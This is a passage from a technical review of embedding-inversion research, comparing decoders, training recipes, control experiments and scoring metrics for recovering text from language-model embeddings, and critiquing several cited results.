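| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The smallest decoder recovers words as well as any of the others, so a 3B model is enough for texts of this length. Using the same model as encoder and decoder doesn't help much either. On embeddings from Llama-3.2-3B, a Llama-3.2-3B decoder scores 0.46 and a Llama-3.1-8B decoder scores 0.45.

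Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decoder's family matters more than its size, but this is less certain because they compared only two families. The 72B Qwen model also beats the 32B one by 0.04, as large as the gap between the 14B Qwen model and the Llama models. The training settings differed too. They trained the Qwen adapters for more passes through the data, and the 32B model's poor result could come from its larger batch and higher learning rate.

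A result in *Language Mixers IV* also suggests that decoder size isn't the bottleneck. Doubling an autoregressive decoder from 8 to 16 layers did not significantly change its loss when the frozen encoder came from a good autoencoder. The same doubling clearly helped a model that predicted text without an embedding.

### Masked mixers and transformers as decoders

The choice between a mixer and a transformer can matter more than size. Badger found in 2024 that, with repeated vectors, masked mixers made far better autoencoders than transformers. Part of this advantage remained after unrolling. In Badger's later tests on 512-token texts, a mixer autoencoder named 92% of tokens correctly, compared with 43% for its transformer counterpart. However, the mixer's embedding had 1,024 numbers and the transformer's had 512. Badger usually matches models by memory and compute, and a mixer can be about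 twice as wide as a transformer that uses the same amount of both. On 256-token texts, the gap narrowed to 99.6% for the mixer and 95.4% for the transformer.

At equal width, the difference mostly disappears. Badger and Neligeorge found that mixer and unrolled transformer autoencoders of the same size trained about equally well after accounting for the mixers' higher speed. *Language Mixers IV* reports a loss of 0.289 for a transformer autoencoder on 512-token texts, slightly better than the 0.292 of a comparable mixer. A transformer can therefore decode a rich embedding almost completely if it receives suitable inputs. In Badger's tests, mixers do this with less compute, and they tolerate repeated vectors.

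The mixer's internal details also matter more for this task than for ordinary language modelling. A mixer can have several heads, each with its own table of weights between positions. A plain mixer autoencoder needed over six times as many training texts to approach the loss of a four-headed one, whereas for next-token prediction the difference was about 5%. Training also became unstable when Badger removed the causal mask from both encoder and decoder, even though a parallel decoder has no later tokens to hide. With unrolled inputs, however, the mask limits position 1 to its own window, so if the window is half-length, half of the embedding can't influence the first token.

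An encoder and a decoder can also work badly together when their architectures differ. *Language Mixers IV* describes a transformer that predicted text using a frozen mixer's embeddings. At least early in training, it did worse than the same transformer without them, even though the embeddings were known to contain a lot of information. Zhao and colleagues passed embeddings between Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models without this problem, but those models are all transformers, and a large adapter translated between them.

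Badger writes that the decoder is "usually of the same size and architecture as the encoder", but doesn't specify which decoder he used to invert the ready-made models BERT-large, Llama and Qwen. For the small models, *Language Mixers IV* describes a decoder with eight layers and a width of 1,024. If Badger also used a mixer of that size on the ready-made transformers, some of the low recovery could come from the mismatch between decoder and encoder. Testing a transformer decoder and a mixer decoder on the same embeddings would show how much.

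## Training the decoder and running the controls

To find out whether a low score comes from the vector or a badly trained decoder, experimenters run controls, which are extra training runs or tests where they know roughly what the result should be.

### The training loop

The experimenter first runs every training text through the frozen encoder and keeps the vector at the last token. If shorter texts are padded, this must be the last real token. In a masked mixer, however, each position has its own row of mixing weights, and the last position's row never trains because it has no next token to predict during next-token training. *Language Mixers IV* therefore reads the second-to-last position in causal mixers.

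A frozen encoder always gives the same vector for the same text, so it needs to process each text only once if the vectors are stored. This saves time if the decoder goes through the texts several times, or if several decoders train on the same vectors. Storing 640,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. In a related experiment, Badger recomputed the vectors at every step to avoid storing them.

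At each step, the adapter or unrolling projection turns a batch of vectors into pseudo-tokens. From these, the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The loss is the cross-entropy, or the average negative log-probability of the true tokens:

L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true token at position i. The loss would be zero if the decoder gave every true token a probability of 1. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the weights of the decoder, the adapter or both to lower the loss, while the encoder's weights stay fixed.

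The experimenter also measures the loss on held-out texts at intervals and can stop training once the loss stops falling. Both central studies instead fix the length of training in advance and shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, during the run. Stopping early would therefore miss the small final adjustments. With such a schedule, it is simpler to save the decoder at intervals and keep the version with the lowest held-out loss. The final score should then come from a third set of texts, because the held-out set was used to choose the decoder.

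### Teacher forcing and label smoothing

Zhao and colleagues train their autoregressive decoder with teacher forcing, giving it the true preceding tokens rather than its own predictions when it predicts token i. This keeps early mistakes from affecting later predictions during training and lets them train all positions in a single pass. Badger's parallel decoder doesn't need teacher forcing because it takes no text as input.

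Teacher forcing can inflate results if it continues at test time, as research on decoding text from EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity) shows. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several well-known systems produce nothing useful without it. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that it raised scores at least threefold, and that the models did as well on random noise as on EEG. Without teacher forcing, their output often began with "He was..." regardless of the true text.

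Zhao and colleagues score text that the decoder generated without seeing the true tokens, so their recovery figures avoid this problem. Their loss figures still have it, because the decoder receives the true earlier tokens when they compute the loss at each position.

During training, teacher forcing can lead a decoder to neglect the vector, because continuing a text from its earlier tokens is often easier than learning to read an unfamiliar vector. Badger met this problem when training decoders to copy a text using the earlier tokens of the copy and vectors from a frozen autoencoder. The vectors held nearly all of the text, but at first they didn't improve copying. They helped once Badger began training with the tokens hidden, so that the decoders had only the vectors to use, and revealed the tokens later. The same sequence might help an inversion decoder that ignores its vector.

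Zhao and colleagues also use label smoothing, which discourages the decoder from becoming overconfident. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the true token a target probability of 1. Smoothing lowers this to about 0.925 and spreads the remaining 0.075 evenly over the vocabulary. The loss then can't reach zero. With the 128,000-token vocabulary of the Llama 3 models, a decoder that matched the smoothed targets exactly would have a loss of about 1.15 nats per token. When comparing losses between studies, it is therefore better to compute them without smoothing.

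### The two recipes

The table shows Badger's settings for 512-token texts and the standard Rep2Text settings for 16-token passages.

| | Badger | Rep2Text |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | FineWeb-edu web pages | 640,000 Wikipedia passages |
| Trained parts | Decoder and unrolling projection | Adapter only |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Adam with weight decay |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 (transformers), 0.0005 (mixers) | 0.001 |
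| Schedule | 500 warm-up steps, then linear decay | Warm-up for 15% of the run, then cosine decay |
| Texts per step | Typically 128 | 1,024 |
| Length of training | 200,000 steps | 3 epochs, about 1,900 steps |
| Compute | Capped at about 24 hours on one H100 | About 7 hours on two A100s |

At 128 texts per step, Badger's decoder trains on about 26 million texts, while the Rep2Text adapter trains on 640,000 passages for three epochs (full passes through the training texts). Rep2Text needs far less data because its decoder can already write English, whereas Badger's has to learn the language as well as the vectors.

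The compute cap comes from Badger's practical definition of invertibility. It keeps the question relevant to what someone could realistically do, but it also makes the results lower bounds, because an attacker with more money could train for longer or try many more settings.

In Badger's tests on small models, the encoder was also not fully frozen. *Language Mixers IV* describes discarding the encoder's table of token vectors, freezing its remaining layers, and training a new table together with the decoder. Badger reports that, in the control experiments, this reduced accuracy less than keeping the old table frozen. But a trainable table lets the encoder's input adapt to the reconstruction task, so the results measure how much text the frozen layers can pass on after this adaptation, which may be more than they passed on before. For the ready-made models BERT, Llama and Qwen, Badger froze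 the table as well.

### More data and longer training

To see how much data Rep2Text needs, Zhao and colleagues trained adapters on 10,000, 50,000, 100,000, 320,000 and 640,000 passages. All eight measures improved with every increase. BERTScore, which compares meaning using another model's vectors, rose from 0.636 at 10,000 passages to 0.782 at 320,000 and 0.798 at 640,000.

The gains from doubling the training set are shrinking but haven't stopped. The first five doublings raised BERTScore by about 0.03 each on average, and the last raised it by 0.016. Zhao and colleagues chose 640,000 passages as a compromise between quality and cost, so a larger training set would probably recover somewhat more of the input text.

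The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of longer training. Smaller datasets got more epochs but also smaller batches, so every adapter trained for roughly 1,900 to 2,500 steps. However, Zhao and colleagues report that training beyond three epochs brought only marginal gains.

Badger's decoders show a clearer limit, with losses that level off and then fall only slightly with further training. A few more hours would therefore be unlikely to turn 5% recovery into 50%, but the vector may still hold information the decoder hasn't extracted. The learning rate falls towards zero during the run, so the loss would eventually level off even if such information remained. A decoder can also get stuck in a poor solution, as the copying experiment showed. Repeating the run with a schedule twice as long would address the first problem, and changing the starting point or training order would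 address the second.

### The positive control

A positive control tests the method on an encoder that is known to hold the text. Badger first trains an autoencoder, then discards its decoder, freezes the encoder and trains a fresh decoder on the vectors. If this procedure works well, the fresh decoder should recover about as much as the original one. Badger reports the following token accuracies on 512-token texts:

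| Architecture | Original decoder, trained with the encoder | Fresh decoder, trained on the frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Masked mixer | 91.8% | 77.0% |
| Transformer | 43.3% | 33.5% |

Badger concludes that training only the decoder doesn't substantially underestimate the information in the vectors. This is reasonable when measured by the entropy ratio, which compares the decoder's loss with that of a uniform guess. For the mixer, the ratio falls only from 0.968 to 0.952. For the transformer, the paper gives a fall from 0.698 to 0.624, but 0.624 seems to be an error, because the reported loss of 2.935 corresponds to 0.675, the value in *Language Mixers IV*.

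Measured in tokens, the underestimate is substantial. The fresh mixer decoder gets 23% of tokens wrong, nearly three times as many as the original. The fresh transformer decoder recovers almost a quarter fewer tokens than the original. Still, a shortfall of this size can't explain the low recovery from causal models. If their decoders fell short by the same proportion, the true recovery rate would be about 6.5% instead of 5%.

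The transformer result has a more serious weakness. The original decoder recovered only 43.3% of the tokens, even though the encoder trained alongside it. The other tokens may be missing from the vector or encoded in a form the decoder can't use. The control therefore shows that a fresh decoder can recover about a third of a 512-token text when the vector contains that much, but not that it would recover 90% if the vector contained 90%.

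The decoder's recovery of only 43% with the autoencoder limits what any transformer result at 512 tokens can establish. The 5% recovery from a causal transformer is well below that, so its vector is clearly harder to decode, but the result doesn't establish how much text the vector contains. The autoencoder's low recovery may be limited to long texts, since transformer autoencoders do far better at 256 tokens. A better control at 512 tokens would use the stronger transformer autoencoder from *Language Mixers IV*, whose loss was about a tenth as high.

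The positive control can catch a broken projection or a decoder that is too weak, but even a perfect result doesn't guarantee that the decoder will work equally well on every other kind of vector. Unlike an autoencoder, a causal model isn't trained to make its embeddings easy to decode, so it could store the same information in a form that is harder to extract.

The positive control also has to match the main experiment. Badger's published control uses the trainable token table, whereas the tests on ready-made models keep everything frozen. Badger found that the control did worse with a frozen table but doesn't say by how much, so the underestimate for the ready-made models may be larger. The control should also use the same kind of text as the main experiment. On sequences of random tokens, Badger's autoencoders had a higher loss than an untrained model, which would make them useless as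 a positive control for that kind of text.

### Random pairs and reversed words

A negative control checks how well the decoder does when the vector contains no information about the text. Zhao and colleagues trained Rep2Text, with Llama-3.2-3B as the decoder, on Mistral-7B vectors each paired with an unrelated passage. In a third run, they kept the correct pairs but reversed the word order of the target text.

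| Training pairs | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.477 | 0.474 | 0.782 |
| Correct, words reversed | 0.423 | 0.410 | 0.738 |
| Random | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.396 |

Token F1 measures token overlap regardless of order, and ROUGE-L measures the longest word sequence the two texts share, allowing gaps. With random pairs, nearly all the overlap disappears, and the training loss rises from 1.33 to 3.08. A decoder with no information about a passage can therefore score only about 0.09 by producing common words and typical Wikipedia phrases. Any overlap above that depends on the vector, though some of it may still be guesswork based on a small hint.

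In the reversed-order test, token F1 keeps 89% of its value, which rules out ordinary sentence completion as the main source of the recovered words. A pretrained decoder is good at continuing English from left to right, but this skill helps much less when the sentence runs backwards, so the scores would collapse if they depended mainly on it. The test doesn't rule out guessing from the topic or format, because a decoder that recognises a disambiguation page can also write its stock phrases in reverse.

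### The no-information baseline

The drawback of random pairing as a baseline is that the vectors still differ, so over several epochs an adapter with many weights can start to memorise which passage goes with which vector. It is cleaner to train the decoder with the same vector for every text and leave everything else unchanged. The decoder then has no pairings to memorise, and it learns the best guess it can make without information about the particular text. Its score on the test texts is the no-information baseline.

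Neither study reports this control for its inversion decoder. Badger uses it for a different purpose, replacing the vectors with vectors of ones in models that use stored memories to help predict the next token. Zhao and colleagues' random pairing is a fair substitute, since a recovery of 0.48 is so far above 0.09 that a slightly different baseline would hardly matter.

The control matters much more for Badger's results, because the recovery from causal models is only about 5%. A parallel decoder given a constant vector can output the most common token at every position and get several percent of English text right. Decoders for an untrained mixer and an untrained transformer both scored exactly 4.67%, as one would expect if both output the same common token at every position. A constant-vector run would test that explanation and show how much of the 5% comes from the vector.

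Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, ran similar controls for images. They asked a language model questions about images that it could access only through an embedding. The model scored 32.9 with the right embedding, 21.1 with embeddings shuffled between images, 20.3 with a vector of zeros and 22.0 with the question alone, so about two-thirds of its score required no information about the image.

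*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, a language model's descriptions of another model's hidden states added nothing beyond what the describing model could get from the original input.

Shuffling is also a quick check on a finished decoder, because it needs no further training. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a simple version for brain recordings that applies one random permutation to the vectors before decoding. The vectors remain realistic but no longer belong to the right texts. Random noise is a weaker check, since it may be unlike anything the decoder saw in training and produce nonsense for that reason alone.

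A decoder given shuffled embeddings can score below the no-information baseline, because it confidently reconstructs the wrong text instead of making a safe guess. The shuffled run tests whether the decoder uses the embedding, and the constant-vector run measures how well a decoder can do without information from the embedding.

### Symptoms of a failed run

Fluent output that is unrelated to the input text suggests that an autoregressive decoder is relying only on its knowledge of language. If shuffling the vectors leaves the score unchanged, the decoder is ignoring them. The stored vectors may be paired with the wrong texts, which can be checked by recomputing the vectors for a few texts and comparing them with the stored ones. If the pairing is correct, the decoder may have learned to depend on the true earlier tokens, and hiding those tokens for the first part of training may help.

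The same symptom can appear when the decoder works but the test texts differ too much from its training texts. Zhao and colleagues trained Vec2Text on Wikipedia and tested it on medical notes. Given a note about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, it produced text about a man who was born and died in New York City. Testing the decoder on held-out texts from its training source will show whether this difference is the cause.

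A parallel decoder that outputs one token everywhere has often learned only which token is most common. Comparing its probabilities across texts and positions helps locate the fault. If they are the same for every text, the decoder isn't using the vector. If they differ between texts but are identical at every position within a text, the decoder is probably a transformer that receives repeated vectors, and unrolling them should help. If they vary across both texts and positions but the same token is always the most probable, the decoder may be working properly but able to extract little information from the vector.

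A sudden spike in the loss usually indicates a numerical problem. *Language Mixers IV* reports such spikes in multi-headed mixer autoencoders, where the encoder's entire training signal passes through one vector. The signal grew too large for the 16-bit number format in use. Switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, prevented the failures.

When the training loss keeps falling but held-out scores don't improve, the first thing to check is the held-out loss. If it has stopped falling, the decoder is probably memorising its training texts and needs more of them. Badger's models have nearly the same training and held-out losses, so they don't seem to be memorising.

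If the held-out loss is still falling, the decoder is improving at a task that doesn't match the final test. Teacher forcing can cause this, because better predictions from the true earlier tokens don't always lead to better text when the decoder has to rely on tokens it generated itself.

Zhao and colleagues found that Vec2Text's corrector, a second network that repeatedly revises the first reconstruction, did not improve reconstructions of Wikipedia text even though its training loss fell as expected. After 50 rounds of correction, ROUGE-1 was still 0.38 for Mistral vectors and had dropped from 0.37 to 0.35 for Llama vectors. They suggest that final-token vectors give the corrector too little guidance about what to change, in which case longer training wouldn't help.

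## Scoring a reconstruction

Badger recovers 35% of tokens from a small Llama model, and Zhao and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 0.48 for a larger one. These scores can't be compared directly because they count different things. The same reconstruction can get 12.5% on token recovery and 0.94 on ROUGE-1.

### Matching words

Suppose the input is "The ferry to Bergen sank in heavy fog", where each word is one token, and the decoder returns "The old ferry to Bergen sank in heavy fog". The only error is the extra word "old" near the start.

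Token accuracy compares the two texts position by position. For an input of n tokens:

token accuracy = (number of positions where the tokens match) / n

Only "The" is in the right position, and every later word is one position late, so the score is 1/8, or 12.5%. Badger uses this measure, excluding padding. It suits a parallel decoder, which is trained to predict the token at each position, but a low score can mean that the decoder recovered the right words but not their exact positions. If the embedding shows that "Bergen" comes fourth or fifth but not which, a parallel decoder has to split the probability of "Bergen" between the two positions, and another token may be more probable at both.

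ROUGE-1 ignores position. It counts the words that the two texts share, with a repeated word counting only as often as it appears in both. Dividing this overlap by the length of the input gives the recall R, and dividing it by the length of the reconstruction gives the precision P. The score combines them:

ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here the overlap is 8, so R = 8/8, P = 8/9 and ROUGE-1 is 0.94. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. The input has seven pairs, the reconstruction has eight, and they share six, so ROUGE-2 is 0.80. ROUGE-L replaces the overlap with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. All eight input words appear in order in the reconstruction, so ROUGE-L is also 0.94.

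Token F1 uses the same formula as ROUGE-1 but compares sets of distinct tokens, so repeated words count once. Exact match is the share of test texts that the decoder reproduces completely. Some studies relax it slightly. For example, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) ignores differences in case and surrounding spaces.

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, define it with the precision of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four:

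BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₖ is the share of k-word runs in the reconstruction that also occur in the input. B lowers the score if the reconstruction is shorter than the input and is 1 otherwise. In the example, p₁ to p₄ are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, so BLEU is 0.75.

The table adds two other reconstructions of the same sentence. None of the three is an exact match.

| Reconstruction | Token accuracy | Token F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
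|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old ferry to Bergen sank in heavy fog | 12.5% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| The ferry to Dublin sank in heavy snow | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0 |
| fog heavy in sank Bergen to ferry The | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The sentence about Dublin scores far higher on token accuracy than the one with the extra word. Token F1 and ROUGE-1 rank the reversed sentence first, and all the other measures rank the extra-word sentence first.

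Scores for real reconstructions also depend on whether the metric counts word order. Zhao and colleagues print one passage that lists four people. The decoder recovered one of the names but put it third instead of fourth, which earned a ROUGE-1 of 0.25. Comparing the words position by position would give zero. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reports that Song and Raghunathan's method, which predicts words without their order, scored 51 on token F1 but only 0.3 on BLEU, both out of 100.

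BLEU is zero for the Dublin sentence because the reconstruction keeps no run of four words from the original. Researchers usually add up the matches over all test texts before dividing, so one such text doesn't make the whole score zero. BLEU is still not very informative about weak reconstructions. Papineni and colleagues found that single-word matches best predicted whether people thought a translation had the right content, while longer matches better predicted how fluent they found it. They suggest shorter runs for poor systems, which is a reason to prefer ROUGE-1 to BLEU when a decoder recovers half the words or fewer.

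Exact match is useful only when reconstructions are nearly perfect. When Vec2Text kept several candidate reconstructions in each round instead of one, its token F1 on 32-token texts rose only from 97 to 99, but its exact match rose from 41% to 92%. Exact match also becomes much harder to achieve as texts get longer. A decoder that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would perfectly reproduce 85% of 16-token texts but only 0.6% of 512-token texts.

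### Words are not tokens

Zhao and colleagues say they recovered roughly half of the tokens, but their ROUGE scores seem to count words rather than tokens. The reconstruction of the Rob James page scores 0.4 because four of its ten words match, and the brackets and colon don't count. Another passage contains "enforce" where the reconstruction has "enforcement". The printed score of 0.63 is correct only if they count as a match, so the scoring program probably reduces words to their stems before comparing them.

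Badger's token accuracy gives no credit for a related form of a word, but it counts punctuation, some of which is easy to guess. A long name that a tokenizer splits into four pieces counts four times in Badger's score and once in ROUGE-1.

Even ROUGE-1 and token F1 can disagree on real text. On the medical notes, Rep2Text's reconstructions of Mistral vectors score 0.37 on ROUGE-1 and 0.26 on token F1. Differences in how the two scoring programs split and normalise text may explain part of the gap, so a study should name the program and settings it used.

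### Scores for meaning

BERTScore gives credit for words with similar meanings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run both texts through a language model such as BERT, which gives every token a vector that depends on its context. They then match each token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For an input with token vectors x₁, …, xₙ and a reconstruction with token vectors y₁, …, yₘ:

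R = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The final score combines P and R as in ROUGE-1. Zhang and colleagues designed the metric to recognize paraphrases that BLEU misses. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". Giving credit for paraphrases is useful in translation, where many wordings are acceptable, but in inversion it gives the decoder credit for words it failed to recover.

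Zhao and colleagues also have GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rate each reconstruction from 0 to 5 on sentence structure, entities (names and similar details) and topic. They divide the ratings by 5. These are some of their examples:

| Passage | Error in the reconstruction | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation page for Rob James | The name is Mark Jones | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
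| List of four people | Three of the names are wrong | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Name and dates of Alessandro Guiccioli | The name is Gustave de Beaumont, with different dates | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A reconstruction with the wrong person and the wrong dates can still get a BERTScore of 0.83, so a high score is weak evidence that the details are correct. Elaasar and Lopes saw the same pattern when they inverted GTR-base, an openly available embedding model. Only 11% of their reconstructions of general instructions were exact matches, yet the BERTScore was above 0.87. They caution that BERTScore doesn't measure whether an attacker recovers names, numbers or personal details.

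The entity ratings are even more misleading. The instructions tell GPT-4.1-mini to give the top mark only to reconstructions that preserve all the key entities, but it gave that mark to two passages with the wrong names. The instructions also mention "equivalent entities in corresponding roles", which may have led it to accept one singer in place of another. For medical notes, they explicitly allow near misses, such as an age within five years of the true one. An entity score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the decoder recovered three-quarters of the names.

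To check GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, Zhao and colleagues asked five volunteers to rate 200 reconstructions. The model's average scores for entities and topic were slightly higher than the volunteers'. Its average for structure was lower than theirs, though comparable to those of several individual volunteers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is a useful substitute for human raters but that its absolute scores should be interpreted with caution.

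This check supports using the ratings to compare large groups of reconstructions, but it compares only averages, so it doesn't show that the model and the volunteers agree on individual texts. The volunteers may also have accepted substitute names. If so, the model's entity score could match theirs without measuring whether the original names were recovered.

Counting names directly is more reliable. Papineni and colleagues describe a method for translations in which people mark the names in the correct text and a program searches for them in the output, ignoring differences such as capital letters and accents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reports that Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names in clinical notes but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, and the figure for names matters more to someone worried about a privacy leak.

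Scores for meaning also need a baseline, because unrelated texts don't score zero. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the average score b of random pairs of sentences and rescaling:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

In the random-pair run described earlier, Rep2Text had a BERTScore of 0.396. Using that as the baseline b lowers the score for correct pairs from 0.78 to 0.64. Topic ratings need a similar comparison, since two unrelated biographies may get some credit just for both being biographies.

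### Cross-entropy and the entropy ratio

The measures so far use only the text that the decoder outputs. Cross-entropy, which is also the training loss, uses the probability that the decoder gives to each true token, so it can reflect partial information that the output doesn't show. Suppose the true token is "Bergen", and the decoder gives it a probability of 0.40 but outputs "Dublin", which has 0.45. Token accuracy counts this as a miss. The cross-entropy for this token is −ln 0.40, or 0.92 nats, compared with 4.6 nats if the decoder had given "Bergen" only 0.01.

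Losses are hard to compare between models with different vocabularies, because picking the right token from 128,000 is harder than from 8,000. Badger's entropy ratio is meant to correct for this. A uniform guess gives each of V tokens a probability of 1/V, so its cross-entropy is −ln(1/V) = ln V for any text. Dividing the decoder's loss L by this value and subtracting the result from one gives:

entropy ratio = 1 − L / ln V

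Most of the experiments use a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, for which Badger uses ln V = 9.03, so the ratio is 1 − L/9.03. (Using ln 8,000 = 8.99 would change the ratios here by less than 0.004.) A decoder that guesses uniformly scores 0, and one that assigns probability 1 to every correct token scores 1. Badger describes the ratio as the fraction of the input's information that the embedding contains.

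The formula gives 1 − 2.935/9.03 = 0.675 for the fresh transformer decoder in the positive control, but the first results table in Badger's paper lists 0.624.

### What is wrong with the zero point

The entropy ratio's main weakness is that it is zero for a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary, which no trained decoder would make. A decoder that ignores its vector still learns how common each token is. If it knows only these frequencies, its lowest possible loss is their entropy H, so its entropy ratio is at most 1 − H/ln V.

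*Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (Zouhar, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the same quantity, which it calls relative redundancy, to judge vocabularies. In one example, a vocabulary of six tokens with fairly even frequencies has a redundancy of 0.03. Adding six tokens that hardly ever occur raises it to 0.14. The same addition would therefore raise the entropy ratio of a decoder that knew only the frequencies from 0.03 to 0.14, though the decoder would have learned nothing about any text.

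The ratio therefore doesn't fully correct for vocabulary size either. Badger's results for 512-token texts may show the effect. Llama has a higher ratio than BERT (0.419 against 0.376), even though the decoder gets fewer of Llama's tokens right (5.3% against 6.0%). Llama's vocabulary is about four times as large as BERT's and probably contains more rare tokens.

The problem is worse for a decoder that sees the true earlier tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' random-pair run, the training loss was 3.08 nats. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that corresponds to an entropy ratio of about 0.74, almost all of which comes from the decoder's knowledge of English.

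Badger's results give a reason to doubt that the ratio measures the fraction of information in the embedding. A transformer encoder with random, untrained weights scores 0.264. By that measure, its embedding would preserve more than a quarter of the information in a 512-token text, but its decoder gets fewer than 5% of the tokens right.

A better ratio would start from the no-information baseline. Let L₀ be the held-out loss of the same decoder after training with a constant vector:

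baseline ratio = 1 − L / L₀

This is zero when the embedding doesn't help the decoder and one when the reconstruction is perfect. Zhang and colleagues' rescaling gives the same value when applied to the entropy ratio, with the no-information decoder's score as b.

Badger doesn't report L₀, but we can use the untrained transformer's loss of 6.643 in its place to show the effect. All three encoders below are transformers that read 512-token texts.

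| Encoder | Loss | Entropy ratio | Ratio with L₀ = 6.643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.643 | 0.264 | 0 |
| Causal model | 6.214 | 0.312 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder, fresh decoder | 2.935 | 0.675 | 0.558 |

The causal model's embedding seems to hold almost half as much information about the input as the autoencoder's when scored by the entropy ratio, but it holds about a ninth as much when measured from the new baseline.

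The exact values are uncertain because an untrained encoder is an imperfect baseline. Its random weights still produce different vectors for different texts, and the decoder may be able to use those differences. This seems to happen with masked mixers. The untrained mixer has a loss of 5.937, well below the untrained transformer's, although both decoders predict the same kind of text with the same vocabulary. If the true L₀ were 7.0, the causal transformer would score 0.11 and the autoencoder 0.58, which is still a much wider gap than the entropy ratio indicates.

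Badger considers token accuracy stricter than the entropy ratio because it is always lower for the same model. But the two scales have different zero points, so a lower number doesn't by itself mean the test is stricter.

### Choosing a measure

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L measure exact wording better than ROUGE-1 because they take word order into account, and one extra word lowers them much less than it can lower token accuracy. Another option is word edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the reconstruction into the original. Zhang and colleagues list it among the older measures for translation. The sentence with "old" needs one deletion, or 0.125 edits per input word, which describes the error better than a token accuracy of 12.5%.

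Topic ratings and BERTScore can show whether a reconstruction keeps the text's general subject, if the study also reports them for unrelated texts. Cross-entropy relative to the no-information baseline is the best of these measures for the quantity of information, because it counts partial information. It works most directly with a parallel decoder. With an autoregressive decoder, the baseline must also receive the true earlier tokens, and the result then shows only what the embedding adds to them.

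Comparing Badger's decoder with Rep2Text would require running both on the same layer and passages, then computing token accuracy and ROUGE-1 for each.

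## How much of the input comes back

Reported recovery ranges from about 5% of the tokens in 512-token web texts to about half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. Differences in text length and predictability seem to explain most of this range.

### Small models at 512 tokens

Badger first inverted small eight-layer models that had been trained in different ways. Some had learned only to predict the next token. Others had learned this and then trained for retrieval, which teaches a model to give a search query and its matching document similar vectors, and to give unrelated documents dissimilar ones. For comparison, Badger also inverted encoders with random weights.

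| Training of the encoder | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.01% | 5.48% |
| Next-token prediction, then retrieval | 5.29% | 5.45% |
| Autoencoding, then retrieval | no result | 5.46% |

Five percent of 512 tokens is about 26. A decoder recovers only two to four more tokens from an encoder trained to predict the next token than from one with random weights.

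The identical 4.67% suggests that both decoders output the most common token at every position, since decoders that recovered individual tokens from different encoders' embeddings would be unlikely to get exactly the same share right. Badger reports no sample outputs that could confirm this.

The table gives little evidence that retrieval training changes how much text can be recovered from a causal model's embedding. Retrieval training raised the transformer's token accuracy slightly but worsened its loss from 6.21 to 6.38. The mixer's accuracy fell slightly, while its loss improved from 5.82 to 5.59. With one result per model, accuracy differences of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily be noise.

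In the last row, a fresh decoder recovered 77% of tokens from a mixer autoencoder, but only 5.5% from one that had been further trained for retrieval. Retrieval training therefore left very little of the text recoverable by this kind of decoder, even though a vector of that size can hold most of it.

Embeddings in search systems can still reveal their input text. Vec2Text reproduced up to 92% of 32-token texts exactly from a retrieval model's vectors. Those texts were a sixteenth as long as Badger's, and Vec2Text could also run its guesses through the encoder and correct them.

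### Ready-made models from 16 to 512 tokens

The small models might recover little text because of their size. To test this, Badger inverted three larger pretrained models: BERT-large, Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B and a Llama model with about a billion weights. The Llama model is listed as 3.1 in the results table, but a 1B model from Llama 3.2 is described in a later experiment. Meta released a 1B model only in the 3.2 series, so "3.1" is probably a mistake.

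Badger trained a separate decoder for each model and input length. The last row uses FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for both training and testing.

| Encoder and texts | 16 tokens | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, web pages | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, web pages | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| BERT-large, web pages | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
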